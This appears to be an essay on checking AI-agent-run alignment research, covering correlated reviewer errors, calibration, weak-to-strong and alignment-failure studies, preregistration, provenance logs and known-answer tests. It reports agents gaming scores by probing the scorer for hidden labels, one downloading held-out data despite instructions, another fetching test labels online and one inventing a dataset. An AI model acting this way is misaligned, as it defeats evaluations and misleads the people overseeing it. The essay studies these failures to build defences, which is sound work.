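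Human review is a fairly low standard for AI reviewers to meet. In both 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two separate committees judge the same submissions. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had run again. An AI reviewer could make many mistakes and still be as consistent as these committees. However, conference reviewers also disagree about how interesting a paper is, so these figures are weak evidence of how reliably they can tell whether its result is true.

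### Two reviewers may be little better than one

If one AI reviewer misses too much, the obvious remedy is to add another. Take 100 flawed reports and two reviewers who each miss 20 of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second reviewer will miss a fifth of the 20 that got past the first, so only 4 get past both. But if the second misses 70% of what the first missed, 14 get past both. In general,

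share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses

The second reviewer misses 20 of the 100 reports in both cases, so its own record can't be used to tell them apart. When the errors are correlated, the first reviewer also missed 14 of those 20, and most of the reports the second reviewer catches are ones the first had already caught.

Adding more reviewers may not help either. These numbers could arise if all reviewers of this kind miss the same 13.5% or so of flaws and each one independently misses 7.5% of the rest. The table shows what happens in that case if half of all reports are sound, the reviewers pass every sound one, and a report needs approval from all of them.

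| Reviewers | Flaws missed by all, if independent | Approved reports that are sound | Flaws missed by all, with a shared blind spot | Approved reports that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 83% | 20% | 83% |
| 2 | 4% | 96% | 14% | 88% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 99% | 13.6% | 88% |

If reviewers share a blind spot, adding a third, or even a thirtieth, catches almost no additional errors. Extra reviewers also raise more false alarms. If two reviewers each wrongly flag a quarter of sound reports, independently of each other, together they flag about 44% of sound reports, and someone has to look into those.

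Real AI reviewers do seem to share blind spots. In one arm of the audit of scientific programs described earlier, all sixteen readings failed to flag 7 of 81 programs marked defective. If each reading had independently missed even half of the faults, a given fault would have had a 1 in 65,536 chance of surviving all sixteen. A few of those 7 programs may have been correct after all, but independent errors can't plausibly explain the rest. The readings came from two families of models, so using a second company's model isn't enough to make errors independent.

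### Where shared errors come from

Two copies of the same model are likely to make similar mistakes because they have the same weights. In the bad-advice experiment, the grader might mistake a brash tone for malice. A reviewer built on the same model could make the same mistake and report that the grader works well. Models from different companies may also share mistakes because they learn from much of the same text.

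Errors can also come from what the reviewers read. If a report leaves out nineteen failed analyses, every reviewer that sees only the report will miss them, however different the models are. If the question is vague, each reviewer may make the same natural but wrong assumption. A reviewer that sees the first agent's reasoning, or another reviewer's verdict, may follow it.

The best way to reduce the correlation is therefore to have each reviewer check the work in a different way. One could read the report, another could trace its numbers through the logs without seeing the conclusions, and a third could write a new test, such as running the grader on harmless answers rewritten in a brash tone. That test doesn't rely on the reviewer's opinion about which answers are malicious. Reviewers should also record their verdicts before they see each other's. Using different models is also worth doing,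 but probably matters less than using different evidence.

Lean works well as a reviewer partly because its mistakes have little in common with a language model's. The weak point is the translation of the problem into a formal statement. If one model writes both the statement and the proof, it can misread the problem the same way in both, and Lean will accept the result. A person can catch this by comparing the statement with the original problem, provided they don't rely on the model's explanation of the statement.

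### Predicting what a colleague would say

Kwa's account of the METR exercise includes Tom Cunningham's suggestion for a kind of AI review, in which agents guess colleagues' comments in advance. An author could also see why the agent expected each comment.

An agent that predicts a colleague's objections could save reviewers a lot of time on the foreseeable ones. If a senior researcher always asks for a comparison model trained on good advice, the agent can learn to ask for it first. The savings are less certain for objections that depend on something the agent doesn't know, such as a private conversation with an AI company or a new worry about last month's experiment. The agent will also miss flaws that the colleague usually overlooks, so a draft can answer every predicted objection and still contain one of those flaws.

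The predictions could also influence the real review. A busy reviewer who sees their predicted comments first may just confirm them, leaving the team without an independent second opinion. Hiding the predictions until the reviewer has written their comments would be safer. The team can then compare the two lists and learn which kinds of objections the agent predicts well.

Cunningham compares his role in the exercise to that of a principal investigator, the senior scientist who runs a laboratory. He thinks many principal investigators lack the time to understand detailed arguments, so their students have little incentive to check them and the laboratory can produce superficial papers. He worries less about agents because "you can always have cheap verification". That reassurance depends on how accurate the verification is and whether it misses the same errors as the agents it checks.

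### Who checks the reviewer?

A team could have a second AI check the first reviewer, but then someone has to check the second, and so on. The regress ends if people know the right answer in some cases and can compare the reviewer's verdicts with it. They only need to check enough reports to measure how often the reviewer is wrong. They can then calibrate their trust in the reviewer, which here means basing it on the reviewer's measured record.

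For example, people might carefully check 100 reports, find 50 flawed and 50 sound, and then give all 100 to an AI reviewer without the answers. If the reviewer misses 10 of the flawed reports, its estimated miss rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 33%. With 200 flawed reports and the same miss rate, the interval would be about 15% to 26%. The precision depends on how many reports people check, not on how many the AI reviews afterwards. At 6 hours per report, people would spend 600 hours checking 100 reports, compared with 30,000 hours for 5,000.

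The same cases can show whether reviewers' errors are correlated. If two AI reviewers each miss 10 of the 50 flawed reports, both would miss about 2 of the same reports if their errors were independent, and about 7 with the correlation in the earlier example. A team can't measure this overlap if it records only each reviewer's separate score.

Once the team knows the error rates, it can estimate how many flawed reports are in a new batch:

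share flawed = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the reviewer catches 80% of flawed reports, wrongly flags 25% of sound ones, and flags 470 of 1,000 new reports. The estimated share of flawed reports is (0.47 − 0.25)/(0.80 − 0.25), or 40%. The reviewer has caught about 320 of these 400, so about 80 of the 530 reports it approved, or 15%, are flawed. The team can use that rate to judge how much to trust an approval, but not to identify which approvals are wrong. The 40% estimate also depends on the detection rate. If the true detection rate is anywhere from 67% to 89%, the share of flawed reports could be between about 34% and 52%, even if the false-alarm rate is exactly 25%.

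The reviewer's stated confidence cannot replace this record. Google DeepMind notes that scientists value AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, partly because it gives a confidence score for each part of a prediction. Google DeepMind describes producing reliable confidence estimates for more open-ended scientific reasoning as an unsolved problem.

Calibration results also go out of date. A reviewer tested on fine-tuning experiments may do worse on experiments about deception, and an updated model may have different weaknesses. Agents can also make the old error rates obsolete, even without meaning to deceive, if they revise each report until the reviewer approves it. The remaining flaws will be the ones the reviewer can't detect. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, for example, the caveats that agents added changed how the papers read without fixing the experiments. The team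 therefore needs new human checks of reports that have passed AI review, and it should keep those cases away from the agents.

The human answers can also be wrong. If people and the AI reviewer overlook the same flaw, the comparison will count a wrong approval as correct, and the measured miss rate will be too low. Planted flaws avoid this problem because the person who planted them knows the answer, but planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Having two people check some reports separately gives a rough idea of how often the human answers are unreliable. This takes more expert time, but only for a small set of cases.

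## Which safety questions have no automatic test of the answer?

A team can calibrate an AI reviewer only on reports whose flaws people already know about, and for some safety questions it can't do even that. A program can measure whether a training method made a model lie less often on a benchmark, but nobody has an answer key for whether a much more capable model will behave well once deployed. Agents have made their most impressive progress on problems that a program can score, as two Anthropic studies from 2026 show.

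### Weak-to-strong supervision

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are better than they are at the task. Weak-to-strong supervision is a small version of this problem, with a weak model in place of the people and a stronger model in place of the advanced AI. The strong model trains on the weak model's labels, including the wrong ones. If it merely copies the weak model, it will be no better. But it may already have the relevant ability from earlier training, and a good method could bring that ability out despite the faulty labels.

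In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, reported giving this problem to nine agents that ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred. The score was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

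Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time after training on correct labels. If the strong model reaches 70% after training on the weak model's labels, it has recovered half of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents worked for five days, or 800 agent-hours, and recovered 97%. In the example above, these results correspond to about 65% and 79% correct. The agents' work cost roughly $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. One of their simpler methods, which recovered 68%, trained the strong model first on the half of the examples where the weak model was most confident, then more gently on all of them.

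The comparison favours the agents. At eight hours a day, the two researchers would have worked about 112 hours, and they tuned known methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit predictions to the scoring server as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set, so some of the 97% may come from fitting that particular test.

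Results on other tasks are therefore better evidence. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, the agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap when the researchers applied it to checking mathematical answers and 47% when checking code. The second method they tried recovered 75% in mathematics but worsened the results on code.

The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, which could easily be noise. Anthropic's shorter account calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 78% of the gap, not 97%. The method depended on the strong model's preferences between answers, which showed only weakly in the production data. Wen and colleagues suspect that a better way of asking the model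 would have helped, so the trial doesn't rule out success at that scale.

The agents also gamed the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. The researchers had removed the correct labels from the agents' environment, but an agent could still work them out by changing only one prediction at a time and seeing whether the score went up.

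The researchers disqualified the entries in which they found cheating. A limit on submissions would have prevented it only if the limit were around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Some of the shortcuts in mathematics and code also worked on harder problems, so testing on those problems didn't reliably expose the cheating, and someone had to examine what the methods did.

Besides doing that inspection, people chose the problem and the two models, removed obvious shortcuts from the data, built the scoring server and gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without those directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered much less of the gap. They still recovered almost three times as much as the researchers had.

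Wen and colleagues say that understanding and verifying the agents' methods took them far less time than inventing them would have. They don't report the hours, but one would expect a saving when a program has already measured whether each method works. They conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimise without overfitting.

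### Ten alignment failures

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues applied a similar approach to ten faults that public benchmarks can measure. For each fault, the agents optimised performance on three to five sets of test questions, and the researchers kept another set hidden. A method's score was the fraction of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one.

| Failure | Benchmarks the agents optimised | Hidden benchmark | Gap closed |
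|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's stated belief) | SycophancyEval, ELEPHANT | SYCON-Bench | 26% |
| Concealing uncertainty | LLM-Uncertainty-Bench, AbstentionBench, a calibration test | SciQ | 39% |
| Hallucination (claims a source doesn't support) | RAGTruth, LLM-AggreFact | SummEdits | 40% |
| Power seeking | MACHIAVELLI, InstrumentalEval | Other MACHIAVELLI games | 41% |
| Privacy violation | ConfAIde, PrivaCI-Bench, PrivacyLens | Questions on EU data protection law | 57% |
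| Social bias | Reference letters, biographies, racial stereotypes | Scenes with two people | 60% |
| Jailbreaks (obeying disguised harmful requests) | HarmBench, JailbreakBench | StrongREJECT | 67% |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | Open-Prompt-Injection, Tensor Trust | InjecAgent | 79% |
| Deception | MASK | DeceptionBench | 82% |
| Reward hacking | Tests of reward-seeking and rubric tampering | MACHIAVELLI, reward against ethics | 96% |

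The agents' overall score was a geometric mean, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scored zero, rather than the 60% an arithmetic mean would give. This rewarded methods that worked on every benchmark. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures, and the gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The methods also helped in almost every test with Petri, a tool that uses one AI model to invent scenarios and question another model over several turns. The Petri results are especially useful because Chen and colleagues didn't use them to select these methods.

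The check for side effects was looser. A method failed if it clearly damaged a model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions, but the samples were so small that a method could pass despite causing a drop of less than roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods lowered scores for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Chen and colleagues say the check rules out a collapse in ability but not a smaller loss.

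Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had up to eight hours to develop a method. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. They report that the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%. But the 85% is an average of the best methods from several runs, while the 20% is an average of all six human ideas. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human idea.

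Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents got a score after each attempt, and their reported result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it probably includes some luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the side-effect check and scored above zero. A researcher who had seen that result might have fixed the problem on the second try. Anthropic takes the results as support for having agents find promising methods and people refine them.

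Once people had set up the benchmarks, their ideas about methods added little. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups did about equally well.

In another test, closer to production, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This is more encouraging than the production trial in April, but the agent optimised the Petri score directly, so Petri could no longer serve as an independent test. The score also covered only the ten chosen failures.

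Agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. They would also get far fewer attempts at a failure that appears only after days of work than at a method that takes half an hour to train.

### When researchers can measure only a proxy

Bowkis and colleagues think the most important questions in alignment research are of this harder sort. They consider a programme in which each generation of agents helps to establish whether the next is safe. Its final product is an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next AI is not covertly pursuing a goal of its own. They set aside agents that deliberately mislead researchers, which would make every result harder to trust. They argue that even honest agents could help produce an assessment that is convincing and badly wrong.

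The first difficulty is measurement, because researchers can't put a powerful AI in a position to cause a catastrophe and see what it does. They have to use proxies, such as its answers to honesty tests, signals from inside the model, or the behaviour of weaker models. Someone then has to judge what those results imply about the real situation, as with the two dozen questions in the bad-advice experiment.

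Some tasks are easy to supervise even without an automatic test. For example, people can easily tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't write down a rule for it. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong. More human feedback won't correct these errors, and training on it may teach agents to make mistakes that people overlook.

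The other difficulty is combining the evidence. Suppose ten papers each suggest that a model is safe, and each has an independent 20% chance of being misleading. The chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. But if they all depend on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are misleading is at least one in ten.

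Such dependencies can be hard to find, because a group of papers can share a problem that a reviewer can't see by comparing them two at a time. A team could base its assessment on a few key papers instead, but if an agent picks them, the team has to trust the agent's choice.

Human research has these problems too. Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be worse with agents, partly because agents produce more work and partly because agents from the same model share weaknesses. Agents may also make mistakes that a reviewer wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Eventually, agents may offer arguments that people can't follow at all.

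These reasons to expect hidden errors don't show how common such errors are. Bowkis and colleagues say that many errors in current agents' work are still relatively easy to catch. They propose having one team prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them, which would show how much of the worry is justified.

### Judging the answer or the process behind it

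People often trust work that they can't check directly. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, April 2025) distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. Someone can evaluate a string theory textbook's output by reading it and checking the claims, or its process by looking at the authors' reputations and the peer review. Most judgments combine the two. A detective may believe a suspect's detailed alibi partly because it is consistent and partly because the suspect seems incapable of inventing it.

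Reviewers usually know less about an agent's process than about a colleague's, so their confidence has to depend more on the report.

Carlsmith suggests studying how AI systems generalise from work that people can check to work that they can't. For example, if people can grade physics problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not at the third, they can train a model on the first level and test it on the second. Success at the second level would be some evidence that the model will also do well at the third. Tools that reveal a model's reasoning or aims could add to that evidence.

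*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, a 2025 post that predates Carlsmith's essay, makes a more specific proposal. It responds to a worry it attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth, two critics of plans to automate safety research. The worry is that if people train AI to do research they don't know how to do themselves, it may simply repeat their misconceptions in a convincing form.

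The post recommends grading an agent on how it investigates a question, rather than on whether the grader agrees with its answer. Graders would check whether the agent changes its mind in response to evidence and identifies the important uncertainties. They would use questions on which they have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policy affects university enrolment. When a company later has to decide whether to deploy a model, several such agents would research and debate the decision.

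Developers could test this approach by withholding everything after 2020 from the training data, then checking whether the agents forecast later events or rediscover later research results. The agents would only need to reach better conclusions than people would without them.

This would save a great deal of checking, because people would decide once whether to trust a way of training agents instead of judging every answer. But that decision is hard to test. Rediscovering known results shows that an agent can find answers people recognise, whereas the deployment question matters because nobody knows the answer. Bowkis and colleagues similarly argue that an agent trained on a substitute task, such as predicting the results of honesty tests, learns no more about honesty than those tests can measure.

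Graders might also reward reasoning that only looks careful. One commenter on the post says the danger is subtly flawed work that is hard to tell from good work, rather than obviously bad research. In that commenter's experience with mathematics and unusual algorithms, finding and fixing a language model's mistakes seems to take longer than doing the work from scratch. The proposal is a reasonable research programme, but it doesn't yet give a team grounds to accept answers that nobody can check.

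### Five bottlenecks in human supervision

Many of these difficulties come from the people who supply the judgments. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute) identifies five bottlenecks in human supervision. Each could affect the bad-advice experiment.

- Judgment is biased and depends on context. A reviewer might rate the same answer as more harmful after reading several mild ones.
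- People hold different values. One may consider a risky investment tip harmful, while another sees it as the customer's own business.
- Attention and throughput are limited. Nobody can read 70,000 answers.
- People are poor at reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. A reviewer may find it hard to say how the model would have behaved with different training data.
- Reviewers can verify only what their expertise allows. Someone who knows machine learning may not recognise bad tax advice.

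More reviewer hours would directly relieve only the shortage of attention. Hiring a tax specialist could help with a lack of expertise, but ten reviewers with the same bias would mostly repeat each other's mistakes, and more reading would not settle a disagreement about values. These limits are separate from the institutional barriers that *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* emphasises.

### How much safety research has a score?

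Wen and colleagues say that most of today's alignment research, unlike the problem they studied, has no outcome that a program can grade. They don't support this with a count, and neither Carlsmith nor Bowkis and colleagues estimate what share of the field a program can grade.

Most research can still be checked without a score. Carlsmith separates work that aims to improve a number from what he calls normal science, in which researchers interpret experiments and test their interpretations with further experiments. He counts the discovery of emergent misalignment as normal science. No single score could show that the discovery was important or correctly explained, but other researchers could repeat it and test rival explanations. Carlsmith expects people to evaluate such work about as well as they evaluate physics or biology, and safety experiments often have the advantage of running faster.

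He is more worried about conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. This includes identifying new ways AI could become dangerous, choosing an overall strategy and building the case that a system is safe. He notes that some people consider conceptual work almost the only kind that matters for alignment, while others consider it nearly irrelevant.

Bowkis and colleagues are less optimistic about experimental work because its results are used in a safety assessment, and people may not discover mistakes in that assessment until after deployment. Carlsmith's comparison with physics therefore holds best for questions that further experiments can settle before a company relies on the answer.

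The division also affects how much agents can speed up the field. Two commenters on the 2025 post disagree about the size of the speedup, and neither offers data. One guesses that agents able to do week-long machine-learning tasks, but without interesting ideas of their own, could make safety work 5 to 10 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, that requires such tasks to make up at least 80% to 90% of the work. The other doubts that they do, and adds that communication and correcting the agents' mistakes would raise the required share.

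One project can contain both sorts of question, so counting whole projects wouldn't show how many safety questions lack an automatic test. In the April study, a program could calculate the performance gap recovered, but no program could determine whether a small model teaching a somewhat larger one is a good stand-in for people supervising an AI far more capable than themselves.

### Can people split a fuzzy question into verifiable ones?

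One response is to break a hard question into parts that are easier to check. Suppose a bank wants to know whether it can safely deploy the model from the bad-advice experiment.

| Smaller question | What can settle it |
|---|---|
| Did the training change the model? | A program |
| How often does it give harmful answers to the test questions? | A program, once someone has written the rubric |
| Does the rate hold with another grader or another dataset? | Further runs |
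| Do the test questions resemble what customers ask? | A comparison with real messages, plus a judgment about which differences matter |
| Which dangerous situations has nobody tested? | Judgment |
| How much should each result count towards the decision? | Judgment |

Splitting the question lets agents handle the first three rows while people concentrate on the rest. But the judgments left to people could still reverse the conclusion. For example, a low rate of harmful answers is little evidence that the model is safe if the test left out the one situation in which it would empty a customer's account.

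Bowkis and colleagues consider decomposition useful as long as each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, and say it is an open question how often that holds in alignment research. Combining the answers is also a problem. In a debate between two AI systems, a judge may be able to reject a logical argument by finding one false step. But a safety assessment combines many probabilities that depend on one another, and existing decomposition methods don't handle those dependencies well.

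Expert judgment may also be hard to split into parts that non-experts can evaluate. Carlsmith doubts that a large group of untrained crowd workers could evaluate new string theory research, even if the task were split into small pieces and AI systems debated the details.

Researchers can test these methods on questions whose answers specialists know but the judges don't. If the judges reach the right answer more often with decomposition or debate, the method helps. Finished research too recent for a model to have seen would also work. Carlsmith also suggests planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments to see whether these methods help people find them.

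Bowkis and colleagues also propose reducing the amount of evidence that people have to combine. An agent would condense a large body of research into a few new studies and would be scored on how well another agent could predict the original conclusions from those studies. People would have less to read, but a condensed version that preserved a wrong conclusion could still score well.

Researchers sometimes make a fuzzy question easier to check by finding a way to measure part of it. Carlsmith points out that more capable models now let researchers test ideas about deception that were once purely theoretical. Chen and colleagues' agents could work on deception because other researchers had already built benchmarks for it.

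Building such a measure takes judgment, but a modest amount can support many experiments. Before accepting a benchmark, Chen and colleagues read roughly 25 of its questions and 25 model answers to them. Their agents then tested more than a thousand methods on the accepted benchmarks.

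## How can an agent-run experiment be made auditable?

An experiment is auditable if someone who took no part in it can check whether its claims are right without trusting the report. Much of the work has to happen before the agent starts, because nobody can recover a log that was never kept or prove afterwards that they made a prediction they didn't record.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

Preregistration means publicly committing to hypotheses, methods and an analysis plan before collecting data. It made behavioural research more credible by discouraging p-hacking, which is trying analyses until one gives the desired result. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that experiments with AI agents as subjects need preregistration too, because they have the weaknesses of human-subject research and some new ones. The case for preregistration is even stronger when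 an agent also runs the experiment, because trying another analysis then takes almost no human effort.

For the bad-advice experiment, the researcher could write the following plan.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does training on bad financial advice make Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct give harmful answers to questions unrelated to finance? |
| Prediction | The rate of harmful answers will be at least 5 percentage points higher than after training on good financial advice |
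| Analysis | A named grader model scores every answer. Harmful means below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence |
| Stopping rule | Train five models on each dataset, each with its own seed. Ask each model 200 questions ten times, then stop |
| Verdict | A difference of 5 points or more supports the prediction, less than 2 points counts against it, and anything in between is inconclusive |

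The stopping rule matters because an agent can easily collect more data after an unfavorable result. Suppose the training has no effect, but the agent tests for a difference at the usual 5% level after each of five equal batches of data and stops at the first significant result. It will report a false effect about 14% of the time.

The agent should be able to read the plan but not edit it. The researcher can store the plan in a file that the agent has no permission to change, and send a colleague the file's hash, a short string calculated from its contents. Changing a single character gives a different hash, so the colleague can later confirm that the plan hasn't changed. If the agent finds a good reason to depart from the plan, it can propose a dated amendment that states whether it had already seen any results. It can also explore freely, as long as the report labels any resulting findings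 as exploratory.

Writing the plan takes little extra time, since the researcher already makes most of these decisions during scoping. But the plan only prevents people from changing their choices to suit the results. If the grader wrongly scores a brash tone as malice, preregistration commits the team to using that flawed grader.

A researcher could also run the experiment in secret and write the "prediction" afterwards. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes a way to prevent this when a language model does part of the analysis, as the grader does here. The team finalizes its procedure using current models, commits to a list of eligible future models, and runs the final analysis on the first one released, which nobody could have tried before the team committed.

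In the paper's experiments, testing on models released after the preregistration reduced p-hacking but didn't eliminate it. Four of the six models still had at least one configuration that would have allowed it, though a researcher would have had to pick that configuration in advance, which is harder than finding it afterwards. The team also has to wait for a new model, so the method is better suited to findings that will support an important decision than to quick exploratory tests.

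### Recording what ran

During the experiment, the software that launches the jobs, rather than the agent, should record which code, data, models, prompts, seeds and settings produced each number, because an agent can describe work it never did. Mo argues that such records should be a by-product of the work, not something researchers write up later. The idea predates language models. The Robot Scientist, an automated system for yeast genetics that Ding and colleagues describe, logged its hypotheses and their provenance in machine-readable form.

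In the bad-advice experiment, the launcher gives every job a number before it starts. It also saves the code version and a hash of each data file, so a reviewer can confirm in seconds that two jobs used the same questions. The numbers also make selective reporting visible. If the launcher issued 60 numbers and the report draws on 30 jobs, the reviewer knows to ask about the other 30.

Company-hosted models need particular care because the company can change them without notice. Mo recommends recording the exact version, the access point and date, the standing instructions and the sampling settings. If the grader changed after scoring the good-advice models but before scoring the bad-advice ones, that change could account for the whole difference in scores, and a reviewer would need dated records to discover this. Grading all the answers in random order would prevent the problem.

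The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, has a general format for provenance called PROV. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines its three basic concepts. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a data file, a model or a chart. An activity takes place over time and uses or generates entities, as a training job does. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, so here the word covers people and organisations as well as software. One result in the example might have this chain:

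bad-advice file → training job 7 → model 7 → evaluation job 17 → answers → grading job 27 → rate of harmful answers

The jobs are activities and everything else is an entity. A reviewer who doubts the rate can trace the chain backwards and see if evaluation job 17 mistakenly used the original model instead of model 7. PROV can also record that the AI agent acted on behalf of the researcher, who keeps some responsibility for the outcome. It can record that an activity followed a plan, too. If the record includes the preregistered plan, a program can compare much of the plan with what ran.

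A chain like this can still mislead. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painter used the paint, but the painting doesn't derive from it. Similarly, if a training script loaded the bad-advice file but trained on something else, the record would correctly show that the job used the file.

PROV also has no specific place for prompts or model responses. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds both. It links each tool an agent uses to the model calls behind it, and each call to its prompt, settings and response. A user can then trace which input led to a decision and which later results depended on it. For many tools, a programmer only has to add one line of code to start the recording.

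Souza and colleagues demonstrated the system on an agent that helps control a metal 3D printer, where a bad decision about one layer can affect all the layers above it. The demonstration was preliminary, and the live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development. The demonstration showed that such questions can be answered from the records, but not that the records help people catch more errors.

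Evaluation frameworks such as Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), already keep many of the records an audit needs. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, Inspect writes a log for every evaluation, with the model, the settings, and each question, answer and score. It writes the log even if the evaluation fails or someone interrupts it, and a retry creates a new log without overwriting the old one. An abandoned evaluation therefore leaves a log unless someone deletes it. According to UK AISI's *Log Viewer*, the viewer also shows the version of the code.

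By default, Inspect saves the raw request and response for only the first few calls to each model and any calls that fail, though the user can ask for all of them. Its logs cover only evaluations, so the training jobs need their own records. Inspect's function for correcting a score keeps the old value and can record who changed it and why, but a user can also edit the log directly and save over it. As soon as a job ends, the launcher should therefore copy its log to storage that the agent can't change.

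The best evidence that such records help is the experiment by Luo and colleagues, in which code and logs raised an AI checker's accuracy from 51% to 74%. The records take up storage, and Mo warns that they can contain private data. In one run by Kirgis and colleagues, the agent saved an access token, which works like a password, in its project files. Before sharing its records, a team should search them for such secrets.

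### Tests with a known answer

An experiment can run exactly as recorded and still be unable to detect harm. The researcher can check for this by running the whole pipeline of scripts, from training to the final rate, on cases where the right answer is known.

| Test | Error it exposes | Extra cost | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that the training worked | The model never learned the bad advice | A few dozen finance questions | Why the model misbehaves |
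| Planted effect | The pipeline misses harm that is there | Another round of grading, or another training job | Whether the pipeline would notice a smaller effect |
| Shuffled labels | The pipeline finds differences that aren't there | Another round of grading | Whether a real difference comes from the bad advice or from something else, such as tone |
| Held-out questions | The agent has fitted its work to the questions it can see | New questions and a separate computer | Whether the questions resemble real use |

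The evaluation script can check the training by first testing each model on 20 new finance questions. Each model should give the kind of advice, good or bad, that it was trained to give. If any model doesn't, the script stops, which prevents the agent from reporting that harmless training had no effect when no training took place.

For the planted effect, suppose the original model has given 2,000 harmless answers. The researcher replaces 200 of them with answers that a person has confirmed to be harmful, without telling the agent which ones. The true rate rises from 0% to 10%. If the grader catches 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, the pipeline will report

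(200 × 0.80 + 1,800 × 0.02) / 2,000 = 9.8%

The grader would have reported 2% before the replacement, so a true increase of 10 points would appear as 7.8. A true increase of 5 points would appear as 3.9, which is "inconclusive" under the plan above. The researcher can then improve the grader or adjust the thresholds before the agent trains anything.

This version tests only the grading and the analysis. To test the whole pipeline, the researcher can have the agent train one more model on insecure code, which Betley and colleagues and later Wang and colleagues found to cause broad misbehaviour. They used GPT-4o, so it's worth choosing an open model that is also known to show the effect. If the pipeline finds no misbehaviour in that model, its failure to find harm from financial advice is very weak evidence that there is none.

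The shuffled-label test checks for the opposite mistake. Each answer has a label showing whether it came from a bad-advice or a good-advice model. Before grading, a program reassigns these labels at random, so the two groups should get about the same score. If the "bad advice" group still looks worse, the label must be affecting the result. For example, the agent might have included the file name "bad_advice_answers" in the grader's prompt.

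Shuffling can also show how often chance would produce a difference of a given size. Here the program should shuffle whole models instead of single answers, because answers from the same model tend to resemble each other. With three models per dataset, there are only 20 ways to divide the six into two groups of three. Even if all three bad-advice models do worse than all three good-advice ones, chance alone would produce that split one time in 20. The plan asks for five models per dataset because the ten can then be divided in 252 ways, which would make the same pattern much stronger evidence.

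Held-out questions are a separate set that the agent never sees. The agent hands over its finished models, another computer tests them on the questions, and the agent gets no score until its work is final. A score after every attempt would let the agent fit its work to the hidden questions, as happened in the study by Wen and colleagues.

Telling an agent to stay away from the test data isn't enough. *DiscoveryAgent* describes a system that downloaded the held-out data for a task on protein mutations despite an instruction not to. Kosmos, another research system in the same comparison, retrieved the test's labels and scores from the internet, and the researchers had to exclude it. Public benchmarks are therefore poor held-out tests for any agent with web access. DiscoveryAgent's records helped limit the damage by letting an AI auditor trace the download to a particular round of work. The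 team then restored the state saved before that round, blocked the relevant addresses and reran only what came later.

The evidence for planted effects and shuffled labels in agent-run research is less direct. The closest case is a test by Luo and colleagues with flipped labels. Several runs scored above the ceiling for an honest method, which revealed that they had replaced or cut down the data. But a test with a known answer catches only errors that push the result in a direction the test can detect. In one run, Agent Laboratory invented a dataset and scored 66%, below the ceiling of 70%. The score looked normal, so somebody had to look at the code or logs to discover what had happened.

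### Linking each claim to its evidence

When the experiment ends, a reviewer has a report and a large set of records. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) points out that PROV records show what a system ran but not why a claim is correct, and that they don't clearly link each claim to its evidence. The agent should therefore supply a table like this one with its report. The results in this example are invented.

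| Claim | Evidence | Who or what can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The bad-advice models learned to give bad advice | Training checks in evaluation jobs 16 to 20 | A program |
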